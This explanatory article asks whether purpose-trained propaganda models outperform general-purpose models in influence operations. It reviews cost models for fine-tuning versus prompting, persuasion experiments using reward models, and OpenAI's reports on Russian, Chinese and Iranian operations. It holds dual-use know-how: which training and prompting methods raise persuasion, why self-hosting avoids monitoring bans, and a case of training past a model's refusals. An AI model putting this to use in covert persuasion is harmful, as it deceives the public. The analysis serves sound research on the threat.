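# Whether purpose-built propaganda models outperform general-purpose models in influence operations

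## The question posed in 2023 and what a cost model predicts

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to shape the opinions of a target audience. Governments, political parties and firms for hire run such operations, mostly online, through fake personas, sham news sites and mass commenting. Large language models, programs that write by predicting which words come next, can now do much of the writing. An operator can use prompts alone to steer a general-purpose model, which its developer built for many tasks, or train a model specifically for propaganda. Both approaches produce passable text, but it is much less clear whether the extra training helps the operator.

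*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) includes among its "critical unknowns" whether it would "be more effective to engineer specific language models for influence operations" than to apply generic ones. Researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI wrote the report after holding a workshop in October 2021 with 30 specialists in disinformation and machine learning. They wanted to work out how language models might change influence operations and what might reduce the threat.

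Their definition of an influence operation applies regardless of whether the message is true or who sends it. It also covers operators with different aims. Some want to persuade, some want to rouse people who already agree, and some only want to distract by crowding an awkward story out of the feed. An especially persuasive model is of little use for distraction, so whether purpose-built models outperform general-purpose ones may well differ from one operation to the next.

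### From a prompted chatbot to a purpose-trained model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters, sometimes hundreds of billions of them, using a very large body of text. This stage is expensive and produces a model that can attempt many tasks. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of task-specific data and costs far less. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen example texts. Developers can also train it against a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. A propagandist's reward model would score each reply by how much it is likely to change a reader's mind.

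How people access a model also matters. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. The developer can monitor those requests, block them and close the customer's account. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it themselves, and after that its developer can no longer see how they use it.

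These choices give an operator a ladder of options, from the most generic to the most bespoke:

1. A prompted chatbot. The operator opens an account with a hosted service such as ChatGPT and types instructions.
2. A self-hosted model. The operator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, out of the developer's sight.
3. An uncensored model. Someone has altered an open-weight model so that it seldom refuses requests. Nobody has trained it to persuade.
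4. A model tuned on house narratives. The operator fine-tunes on its own articles, slogans or posts, so that the right slant and style come without much prompting.
5. A model trained on reactions. The training data record what audiences clicked on or, better, how far their opinions moved.
6. A model trained from scratch. The operator pays for pre-training as well.

Training serves influence work only in steps 4 to 6, and only those models count as bespoke.

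An operator could mean four things by a "better" model. It might produce usable text at a lower cost. It might refuse less often and put no account at risk of a ban. It might have a larger persuasive effect, which researchers measure as the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people who saw a message and a control group. Or it might help the operation reach more people. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an uncensored model never gets its user's account banned, but it may still write worse than the chatbot it replaces.

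### The case for tuning and the case against

Goldstein and colleagues gave several reasons a propagandist might want a specialised model. Adapting a smaller, weaker model to a narrow job would cost less than building a large general one, though they could not say how much less. They thought this kind of fine-tuning was probably beyond most individuals but feasible for any state, and for many firms and wealthy people. An operator could also train the model on click-through rates or other engagement data, so that it learned to write whatever drew a response. Advertisers have commercial reasons to develop this technique, and propagandists could learn it from them. A subtler option was to manipulate the training data. If the data paired every mention of some group with false negative news, even an innocent summarising tool built on the model might produce slanted text.

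The same authors note in another chapter that clicks and shares are inadequate proxies for social influence, which is a weakness in the click-data idea. A model trained on clicks learns to get clicks, and whether it also changes minds depends on how closely clicks correlate with opinion change. For this reason, experimenters have since trained models on measured opinion change instead.

On the other side, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could already write slanted news articles without special training, and tweet-length propaganda was close to a solved problem. If most operations rely on large numbers of short posts aimed at people paying little attention, a more refined model adds little, and a large investment in one brings diminishing returns. General progress might also give propagandists the same gains without specialized training, since better reasoning could produce better arguments. Goldstein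 and colleagues also gave some weight to convenience. AI-generated profile pictures became common in influence operations once websites offered them at a click, and the researchers suspected that operators might not have bothered otherwise.

GPT-4chan is an early example of tuning a model for style. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for racist and misogynist talk. The dataset was public and held more than 134 million posts, according to the case study *Automated Trolling*. Bots running the model then wrote over 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the site disabled access.

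Accounts differ on how well the bots passed as human. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that they mostly fooled the board's users. The Gradient (2022), an AI magazine, described users who were confused at first but soon realized from the frequency of the posts that they were dealing with a bot. Kilcher himself called some of the posts "somewhat incoherent".

GPT-4chan's creator challenged critics to name a harm that GPT-2 or the untuned GPT-J could not have done equally well. The Gradient replied that tuning had reduced the work for anyone who wanted such a bot. The project does not rule out either claim, because it did not test the same bots on an untuned model with a good prompt or measure whether any reader's opinion changed. It does show that one person, with public data and about three months of work, could make a model write like a particular community. Speaking to CyberScoop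 when the report came out, Goldstein warned against "threat inflation".

### What a usable post costs

The 2023 report also included a short cost calculation. A human reviewer has to read the model's outputs and throw out the bad ones, so the model pays for itself only if reading is enough faster than writing. If one output in five is usable, the reviewer must read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Musser, who co-authored the report, expanded this calculation into a full cost model in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023).

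Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *a* the factor by which reviewing is faster than writing, and *c* the cost of running the model for one output. The usable-output rate, *p*, is the share of outputs that the operator could post after a light edit. With a hosted model, the developer detects the misuse with probability *d* per output, and each detection costs the operator *B*, mostly for staff time spent setting up a new account. A tuned or purpose-trained model has no such risk but adds a fixed cost *F*, spread over *n* usable posts.

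| How the operator gets its posts | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| People write them | w/L |
| Self-hosted model, no tuning cost | (w/(aL) + c)/p |
| Hosted model with monitoring | (w/(aL) + c + dB)/p |
| Tuned or purpose-trained model | (w/(aL) + c)/p + F/n |

Musser took wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and output (5 to 25 posts an hour) from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, chiefly the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm. A later figure fits these ranges. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of persuasion by chatbots, cites a report that Russian troll-farm workers earn $660 a month for 100 comments a day, or about 30 cents a comment over 22 working days. The review speed-up is less certain because nobody had measured it for propaganda, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who accept or reject AI suggestions.

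At the midpoints of the ranges, w is $5.47, L is 15, a is 6 and c is about one cent. A post written by hand then costs 36 cents. Reviewing one machine output costs 6.1 cents, or 7.1 cents including the cost of running the model. The model therefore breaks even with human authors when about 19% of its outputs are usable. Musser instead drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and got an average of 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Over ten million posts, a model with 75% usable outputs would save around $3 million.

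So far this is an argument for using some language model. Raising p from 0.85 to 1, which compares a good model with a perfect one, lowers the cost of a usable post from 8.3 cents to 7.1 and so saves about 1.2 cents per post. If training the perfect model costs $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, the operator needs roughly 370 million posts to recover the money. Musser's sampled estimate is 410 million, with an interval from 82 million to 1.1 billion.

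Few operations approach that scale. Musser used data that Twitter released on the covert campaigns it removed between October 2018 and December 2021 to estimate that the largest national totals, Serbia's and Saudi Arabia's, were about 17 million tweets each. These are undercounts, and one academic study estimated that the Chinese government posts 448 million comments a year. But officials scattered across different offices write those comments, and no single office would both pay for a training run and receive the savings. An operator would also fail to recover the cost of training if someone released an equally good free model too soon, and in 2023 such a release already looked likely.

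The result depends on keeping a human reviewer. Musser calculates that a model reliable enough to run with no human involvement would recover $4.6 million after 10.7 million posts when compared with writing by hand. The same formula gives a saving of about 7 cents a post over the cheap tuned model and its reviewer, so the unsupervised model would need about 63 million posts to break even against that option.

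Musser assumes that $600 of fine-tuning can bring an open-weight model to a p of 0.85, the same as a hosted model whose developer catches one output in a thousand. The tuned model is then cheaper for any campaign longer than about 130,000 outputs, with an interval from 38,000 to 420,000. An operation could produce that many in weeks. The $600 comes from a Stanford project that tuned a model to follow instructions in general, so it is a guess at the cost of tuning one for propaganda, and it leaves little room for engineers' wages. But the break-even point rises only in proportion to the fixed cost, so a $10,000 project would pay for itself after about 2.2 million outputs.

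The cost model predicts that fine-tuning an existing model pays off early, but that training one from scratch almost never does. Musser drew the same conclusion even for states in a plain-language summary, CSET's *How much money could large language models save propagandists*.

In the $600 comparison behind the first prediction, the tuned model and the hosted model are equally good at producing usable text, so the entire saving comes from avoiding bans. That is an argument for self-hosting, and it supports tuning only if the operator cannot download a model that already performs that well. Where a free model is available at 0.85, tuning has to recover its cost by raising p. At the midpoints, recovering $600 takes about 70,000 posts if tuning raises p from 0.85 to 0.95, but about 750,000 if p starts at 0.94.

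### What has changed since 2023

Musser's prices are from the summer of 2023, when OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of GPT-4 output. Providers bill by the token, which is a word fragment, and a short post is about 40 tokens long. The top price has fallen only a little since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists that model, released in September 2026, at $50. Prices for lesser models have fallen much further. OpenAI's rate table lists GPT-6 Sol at $10, and Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, gives 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family. At Luna's rate, a post costs two thousandths of a cent. Long prompts and hidden reasoning raise the cost, but a post on GPT-6 Sol would still need about a thousand output tokens to reach Musser's one cent.

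Lower running costs barely change the result, because labour was already most of the cost. Setting c to zero raises the break-even for training from scratch from about 370 million posts to about 430 million, because each wasted output then costs less and a perfect model saves less by avoiding waste. The $600 comparison does not change, because running costs are the same on both sides and cancel out.

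Training has also become cheaper, which has the opposite effect. Goldstein and colleagues noted a 2022 project that trained a model of GPT-3's quality for under $500,000. At that price the threshold would drop to around 40 million posts, which is close to the size of the largest campaigns. But a model of GPT-3's quality is no longer worth having, because free models are much better. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) ranked Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and Google's Gemini as the best of the models it tested. It put the monthly cost of producing ten articles a day at about $4,500 by conventional means, 30 cents with Gemini and $9 with Llama on a rented server.

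Commercial prices support the same conclusion. When OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentioned growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Woolf (2026) observed in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, Luna would have lost to one of those models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. If a free model already gives a p of 0.95, a perfect model would save only about a third of a cent per post, and a $4.6 million training run would take about 1.4 billion posts to recover its cost. The case against training from scratch is therefore stronger now than when Musser made it. The cost case for fine-tuning has probably weakened too, at least where the operator only wants acceptable short posts.

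All of this assumes that operators minimise costs, and Musser doubted that many do. Analysts in 2018 expected a wave of Russian deepfakes, but few appeared until image generators became easy to use years later. By April 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's stock refusal message as if it were a tweet, which suggests that their operators had chosen the most convenient tool and were not reading its output. Such operators may keep using a monitored chatbot long after a tuned model would have been cheaper. Some agencies may not want to save labour at all, if their budgets grow with their headcount.

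The cost model also leaves out two of the four senses of "better", persuasiveness and reach. A post counts towards p if the operator would be willing to publish it, whether or not it changes anyone's mind, and the formulas don't include how many people see it. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than generating text for it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports spending $199.74 on advertisements to recruit people to talk with a persuasive chatbot, which led to 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents to run the model. Assuming these conversations were as persuasive as those in its survey experiments, the paper estimates a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for conventional video advertising. A model with twice the persuasive effect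 would halve the cost per persuaded voter, whereas one that was free to run would save about five cents per conversation.

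## Experiments that trained models to persuade

Training a model to persuade is worthwhile if each of its conversations or posts then changes readers' views more. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, three survey experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people, counted as 76,977 participants because some took part more than once.

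All participants were British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each rated a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. In most conversations the model argued for the statement. A control group chatted about something harmless, such as cats or office work.

### Two ways to learn from measured opinion change

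The first experiment produced many conversations with known outcomes. In the second, Hackenburg and colleagues used these conversations to train the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1.

One method was imitation, a form of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers dropped the conversations held by the weakest models. For each remaining conversation, they predicted the participant's final opinion from the starting opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which participants had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained Llama to copy about 9,300 of them.

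The other method left Llama unchanged and added a reward model. To build it, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 56,283 conversations to predict a participant's final opinion from a conversation cut off at any point. During the live chats, Llama wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

Imitation raised the persuasive effect by 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.230). The reward model raised it by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The third experiment applied the reward model to hosted models as well, with 20 candidates per turn.

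| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | – | 9.7 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | – | 11.8 | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | – | 12.7 | – |

Imitation probably failed because one person's change of opinion is a poor measure of the conversation's quality. People misread the scale or change their minds for reasons unrelated to the conversation, and selecting the conversations with the largest opinion changes picks up a lot of that noise. A reward model trained on all the conversations can average some of it out.

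The paper's headline figure, a 51% gain in persuasiveness, comes from the small Llama's rise from 5.9 to 9.0. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". That is true of the August 2024 GPT-4o but not of the March 2025 version, which had no persuasion training from the researchers and still beat the best tuned Llama by nearly two points.

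The small model also relied on a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. An operator who copied this setup would send every draft reply to OpenAI for scoring, and so lose the privacy that makes a self-hosted model attractive. An open-weight reward model might work just as well, but the experiment did not test one.

The raw conversations used as training data are not public, so an operator would have to collect its own. Collecting 56,283 conversations at $3.68 each, the price in the advertising trial described earlier, would cost about $207,000, excluding the cost of getting people to answer an opinion survey before and after each one. A state could afford this, but a small firm would find it much harder to justify.

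### Cheaper ways to the same gain

One prompt increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The prompt to include many facts and pieces of evidence was 2.29 points more persuasive than a bare instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, was less persuasive than the bare instruction.

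Size had a smaller effect, with a tenfold increase in pre-training computation associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Personalising replies with details about the participant added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. The reward model added only 0.63 points when used with hosted models that their developers had already tuned for general use. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

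A developer's general-purpose tuning can make a model more persuasive by as much as persuasion training does. In the first experiment, the researchers tested two versions of Qwen1.5 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The version with only the researchers' own basic chat training scored 6.3 points, and the chat version that Alibaba released scored 8.7. The 2.4-point gap is about the same as the reward model's gain on Llama, although neither Qwen version was trained specifically to persuade.

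The Llama models also had only the researchers' basic chat training, so the comparison starts from a weaker model than an operator would download. Part of the 2.32-point gain may reflect improvements that Meta's own chat version already had. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added 3.5 points, more than persuasion training added to any model in the table.

The reward model chose among replies written under a single prompt. It could do better, because the researchers expect that using several prompts would give it a wider range of replies to choose from. They also estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who started out opposed, compared with averages of 9.4 and 15.2 across all conditions.

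The journal version reports the same main training results as the preprint that Hackenburg and colleagues posted in July 2025. It makes only small revisions, such as changing the figure for initial opponents from 26.5 points to 26.1.

### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation, which did not make them reliably more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than its predecessor. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate,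 compared with 16% on average.

Models that made more checkable claims changed more minds, and this seems to explain their persuasiveness better than lying does. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive (−0.73 points, p = 0.157). Inaccuracy may still accompany persuasion, because a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

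The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, and across prompts each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. The added claims would therefore account for roughly 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model's effect probably also depended on something other than the number of claims.

### A tuned Llama against GPT-4

Influence operations mostly publish posts and articles, and rarely hold nine-minute conversations. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested written texts in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* and found that imitation did help. They recruited 835 US residents on Prolific and assigned them to five groups. Each person read one text on each of ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny or expand the Supreme Court, and rated the issue before and after reading. Every model tailored its texts to the reader's profile.

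The researchers started from an uncensored version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It still refused to write persuasively on request, so they first trained it on text from conspiracy websites, which made it comply. Next they fine-tuned it on a dataset of claims and matching arguments published by the AI developer Anthropic. Finally, they used preference optimisation, training the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had persuaded readers more.

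| What participants read | Mean change of opinion (points on the rating scale) |
|---|---|
| One neutral sentence | 0.056 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy text | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning beat conspiracy training alone by 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). Preference optimisation had no detectable additional effect (d = 0.03), and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral sentence (d = −0.01).

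Dalmiere and colleagues did not directly test the tuned Llama against GPT-4, the most important comparison here. Their means and standard deviations imply a difference of about d = 0.53, and the 95% intervals for the two groups do not overlap. If that is right, a small purpose-built model clearly outperformed a general-purpose one.

There are good reasons to doubt this result. A full argument from GPT-4, tailored to the reader, moved people no further than a single neutral sentence such as "The penny should stay in circulation." In the British experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points out of 100, even without a conversation. GPT-4 is an older model, but it is hard to believe that it has no persuasive effect at all. Either something about the prompts or the setting made its texts unusually weak, or there is an error in the results.

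The paper's supplementary analysis suggests an error. There, among participants with middling initial opinions, GPT-4 scored 0.127 above the neutral text, and the preference-optimised model scored 0.121 below the fine-tuned one. The table above gives differences of −0.002 and +0.007. Swapping GPT-4 and the preference-optimised model in the table changes these to 0.129 and −0.124, almost exactly the supplementary figures. The researchers may have swapped two labels in one of the analyses, although this would not explain every discrepancy. If the mistake is in the main results, GPT-4 was as persuasive as the fine-tuned Llama, and preference optimisation eliminated the gain from fine-tuning. The data are public, so someone could check, but until then the GPT-4 comparison should carry little weight.

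The benefit of persuasive fine-tuning does not depend on those two labels. Imitation probably worked here and not in the British study because the starting models were very different. Hackenburg and colleagues started with a model that could already hold a conversation and follow an instruction to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues started with one that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, and almost any training on orderly arguments should improve on that. Their fine-tuning data included both weak and strong arguments, so the model was learning how to argue for a claim, but not which arguments work best. Only the preference stage used measured persuasion to distinguish weak arguments from strong ones.

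The experiment did not compare the tuned Llama with a similar free model that is willing to follow a persuasive prompt, which is the comparison an operator would want. The researchers also did not register their analysis plan in advance, which they attributed to an oversight.

### The general-purpose baseline has moved

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newest model in the British study dates from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later general-purpose models on 19,145 participants and compared some of the models with real campaign advertisements.

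In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four chatbots that argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition at state colleges. On average, the chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 and 5.9 points. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault blanked out the advertisement, so the researchers had to use an adjusted result from an earlier study instead. That study used an older model, Claude 3.5, and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

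A second round in November 2025 tested newer models but did not include an advertisement for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. These figures measure how many people switched to the chatbot's side, so they are not on the same scale as the British ones.

Refusals were not an obstacle either, as the chatbots agreed to persuade in every August conversation and Claude declined once in November. But the task was to argue openly about mainstream policy, and the models may refuse an operator who asks for fake personas or invented atrocities.

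The effect of the information prompt, which worked well in the British study, depended on the model. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A persuasion technique may therefore need retesting whenever the underlying model changes. This is a disadvantage for operators who have paid for a bespoke model, because general-purpose models improve at no cost to them. None of these experiments compared a persuasion-trained model with the general-purpose models of late 2025.

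### Training on likes and on simulated readers

Likes and clicks are much easier to collect than measurements of people's opinions. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Singh and colleagues that searched 180 million promotional tweets and found 1.57 million pairs in which the same author had posted two similar tweets close together and one had received far more likes. A larger model then wrote explanations of why the more popular tweets had done better, and a small model trained on these explanations outscored GPT-4 at making text more persuasive.

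This is close to the click-data idea that Goldstein and colleagues raised in 2023, and it shows that the training data exists in huge quantities. Pairing tweets by the same author removes some obvious confounders, such as one account having more followers than another. Likes don't measure whether readers changed their minds, but that may not matter to an operator who wants reach.

Simulated readers are cheaper still. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A second language model played the reader. Their framework comes from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory in which a sender chooses what information to reveal and a rational receiver updates its beliefs accordingly. The reward for a message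 was

*r = v(a) − v₀*

where *v(a)* is the value to the sender of the stance *a* that the reader ends up taking, and *v₀* is the value the sender could expect from the reader's prior beliefs alone. A message earns a positive reward only if it improves on saying nothing.

The small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and the gains carried over to other simulated readers. But the experiment did not test whether the model could persuade people. The 45 human participants read transcripts and judged whether the simulated reader had updated its beliefs sensibly. Cheng and You cite earlier work by Anthropic in which models' ratings of persuasiveness matched human judgments poorly. It is therefore unclear whether a model trained this way learns to persuade people or only learns the quirks of language models.

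### From paid surveys to covert posts

Even the experiments on people took place under conditions that an influence operation rarely has. Participants in the British study knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI. They could collect their fee after two turns, but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Dalmiere and colleagues asked people to spend at least 45 seconds on each text. Someone scrolling past a covert comment may give it a second or two, and does not know that a machine wrote it or that a government paid for it. These studies did not test whether such concealment makes a comment more persuasive, or whether it backfires if the account looks fake.

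Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the ranking of techniques should carry over from paid participants to the wider public, because results from the two kinds of sample have agreed in past survey experiments. This argument accounts for differences in who takes part, but not in how closely they pay attention. The researchers also tested the reward model only in conversation, where it could influence every turn, whereas a single post would give it only one chance to persuade.

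An influence operation may also gain more by spending on attention than on persuasion training. If one in a hundred people who scroll past a post read it as carefully as a survey participant, and the British results apply to them, the reward model's gain of 2.3 points per reader would be about 0.02 points per person reached. Getting two people in a hundred to read that carefully instead of one, with no persuasion training, would add about three times as much.

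## Operations that used commercial chatbots

Companies that host chatbots can observe how propagandists use them, which survey researchers cannot. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT for much the same tasks as office workers do. The few operations that reached large audiences seem to have done so through popular accounts and real news outlets more than through the quality of their text.

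### Two operations older than ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations, including Spamouflage and Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of real news outlets. Meta had written about Doppelganger by September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and the US Treasury has linked it to the Kremlin (Michigan Public, 2024).

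Spamouflage is a Chinese network of fake accounts that praises China and attacks its critics. In 2023, Meta attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In 2022, the network ran a campaign against Lynas Rare Earths, a company that planned to open a processing plant in Texas, and then targeted two other firms that might have reduced Western dependence on Chinese minerals.

The operators of Doppelganger and Spamouflage used commercial chatbots for tasks that did not require a specially trained model. Doppelganger's operators used ChatGPT to write comments in five languages for X and the meme site 9GAG, translate and edit articles, write headlines, and turn news stories into Facebook posts. Spamouflage's operators generated posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, researched what people were saying on social media, and debugged code for databases and websites. They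 once generated a post attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, along with every reply to it, to make it look as if real people were joining in.

The operators did not use chatbots for all their writing. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) describes Spamouflage accounts that alternated between ChatGPT's text and clumsy posts apparently written by people working in a foreign language. Doppelganger posted its comments among memes that were sometimes years old. It also captioned a video about Gaza with a comment about Ukraine, and another Russian operation, Bad Grammar, posted ChatGPT's refusal messages. A more persuasive model would not have prevented either mistake.

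### How far the content spread

OpenAI rates operations on the Brookings Institution's six-point Breakout Scale. In Category 1, the content stays on one platform and nobody outside the operation spreads it. In Category 2, it appears on several platforms but does not reach real communities. Category 3 content reaches some of those communities, and Category 4 content gets into mainstream media. The top two categories are for operations that draw in prominent people or affect politics and policy.

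None of the five operations in 2024 rose above Category 2. OpenAI concluded that its models had helped them produce more text with fewer language errors, but had not meaningfully increased their audience. Several later operations did better.

| Operation and date of OpenAI's report | Apparent origin | Main uses of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger, May 2024 | Russia | Comments, translation, headlines | 2 at most |
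| Spamouflage, May 2024 | China | Posts, research, code | 2 at most |
| Fish Food, February 2026 | Russia | Posts, translation, business proposals | 3 (top end) |
| No Bell, February 2026 | Russia | Articles and posts about Africa | 4 (low end) |
| Trolling Stone, February 2026 | Several countries | Articles and comments about an arrest in Argentina | 4 (low end) |
| Two campaigns on US technology policy, June 2026 | China | Comments, cartoons, work reports | 1 and 2 |
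| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russia | Promotional posts, logos | 3 (low end) |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Russia | Internal reports, some fake documents | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Iran | Articles, pitches to editors, comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

The categories measure how far content travels beyond the accounts that planted it, not audience size or whether anyone changed their mind. Fish Food scored a 3, although it supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. No Bell's largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, but the operation scored a 4 because African news sites published its articles under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who does not seem to exist.

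Fish Food also produced something close to a controlled comparison. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven tweets that one user generated with a single prompt. Six different X accounts posted six of them. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

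OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the text. The numbers support this, although the top tweet also got three or four times as many views per follower as the bottom one (about 0.25 compared with 0.07). Better wording, timing or X's recommendation system could account for some of that difference. Even if wording explained all of it, training a model would not reduce the roughly 700-fold difference in followers.

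### Comments, fronts and false bylines

The two Chinese campaigns of June 2026 resembled the old pattern of mass commenting. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces one to a team that probably worked at a private Chinese technology company that served provincial governments. Its members posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, often alongside links to genuine news stories. The other campaign attacked US tariffs and technology policy, partly through cartoons. Its operators told ChatGPT to draw only President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping.

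Most of these posts got little or no engagement. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category 1, and CyberScoop reports that the other campaign was rated Category 2. CyberScoop also notes that OpenAI has a stake in the issue because it wants to build data centres in the United States, though the company did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind domestic opposition to them.

By August, OpenAI had found a more elaborate Russian operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation centred on the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The institute's index ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, but not to write the site's articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found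 that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong people. The promotional posts typically got few views, while the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* followed in October and covered the operations Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark had a research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Russian operators apparently controlled it through a fake persona and hired local people who did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees wrote much of the published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to produce fake leaked documents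 and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated widely enough to prompt official denials.

Dark Clark is the first operation that OpenAI has placed in Category 5, for reasons that have little to do with language models. The operators claimed in internal reports that they had used a fake email address to pose as a regional education authority in Lima. They told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Writing the email did not require a language model. The operators also took credit for other events that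 they had nothing to do with, so their account may be unreliable.

Bogus Bylines is a better test of what an operation can achieve with a chatbot's prose. Its Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, which scored a 4. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which scored a 2 because hardly anyone read them.

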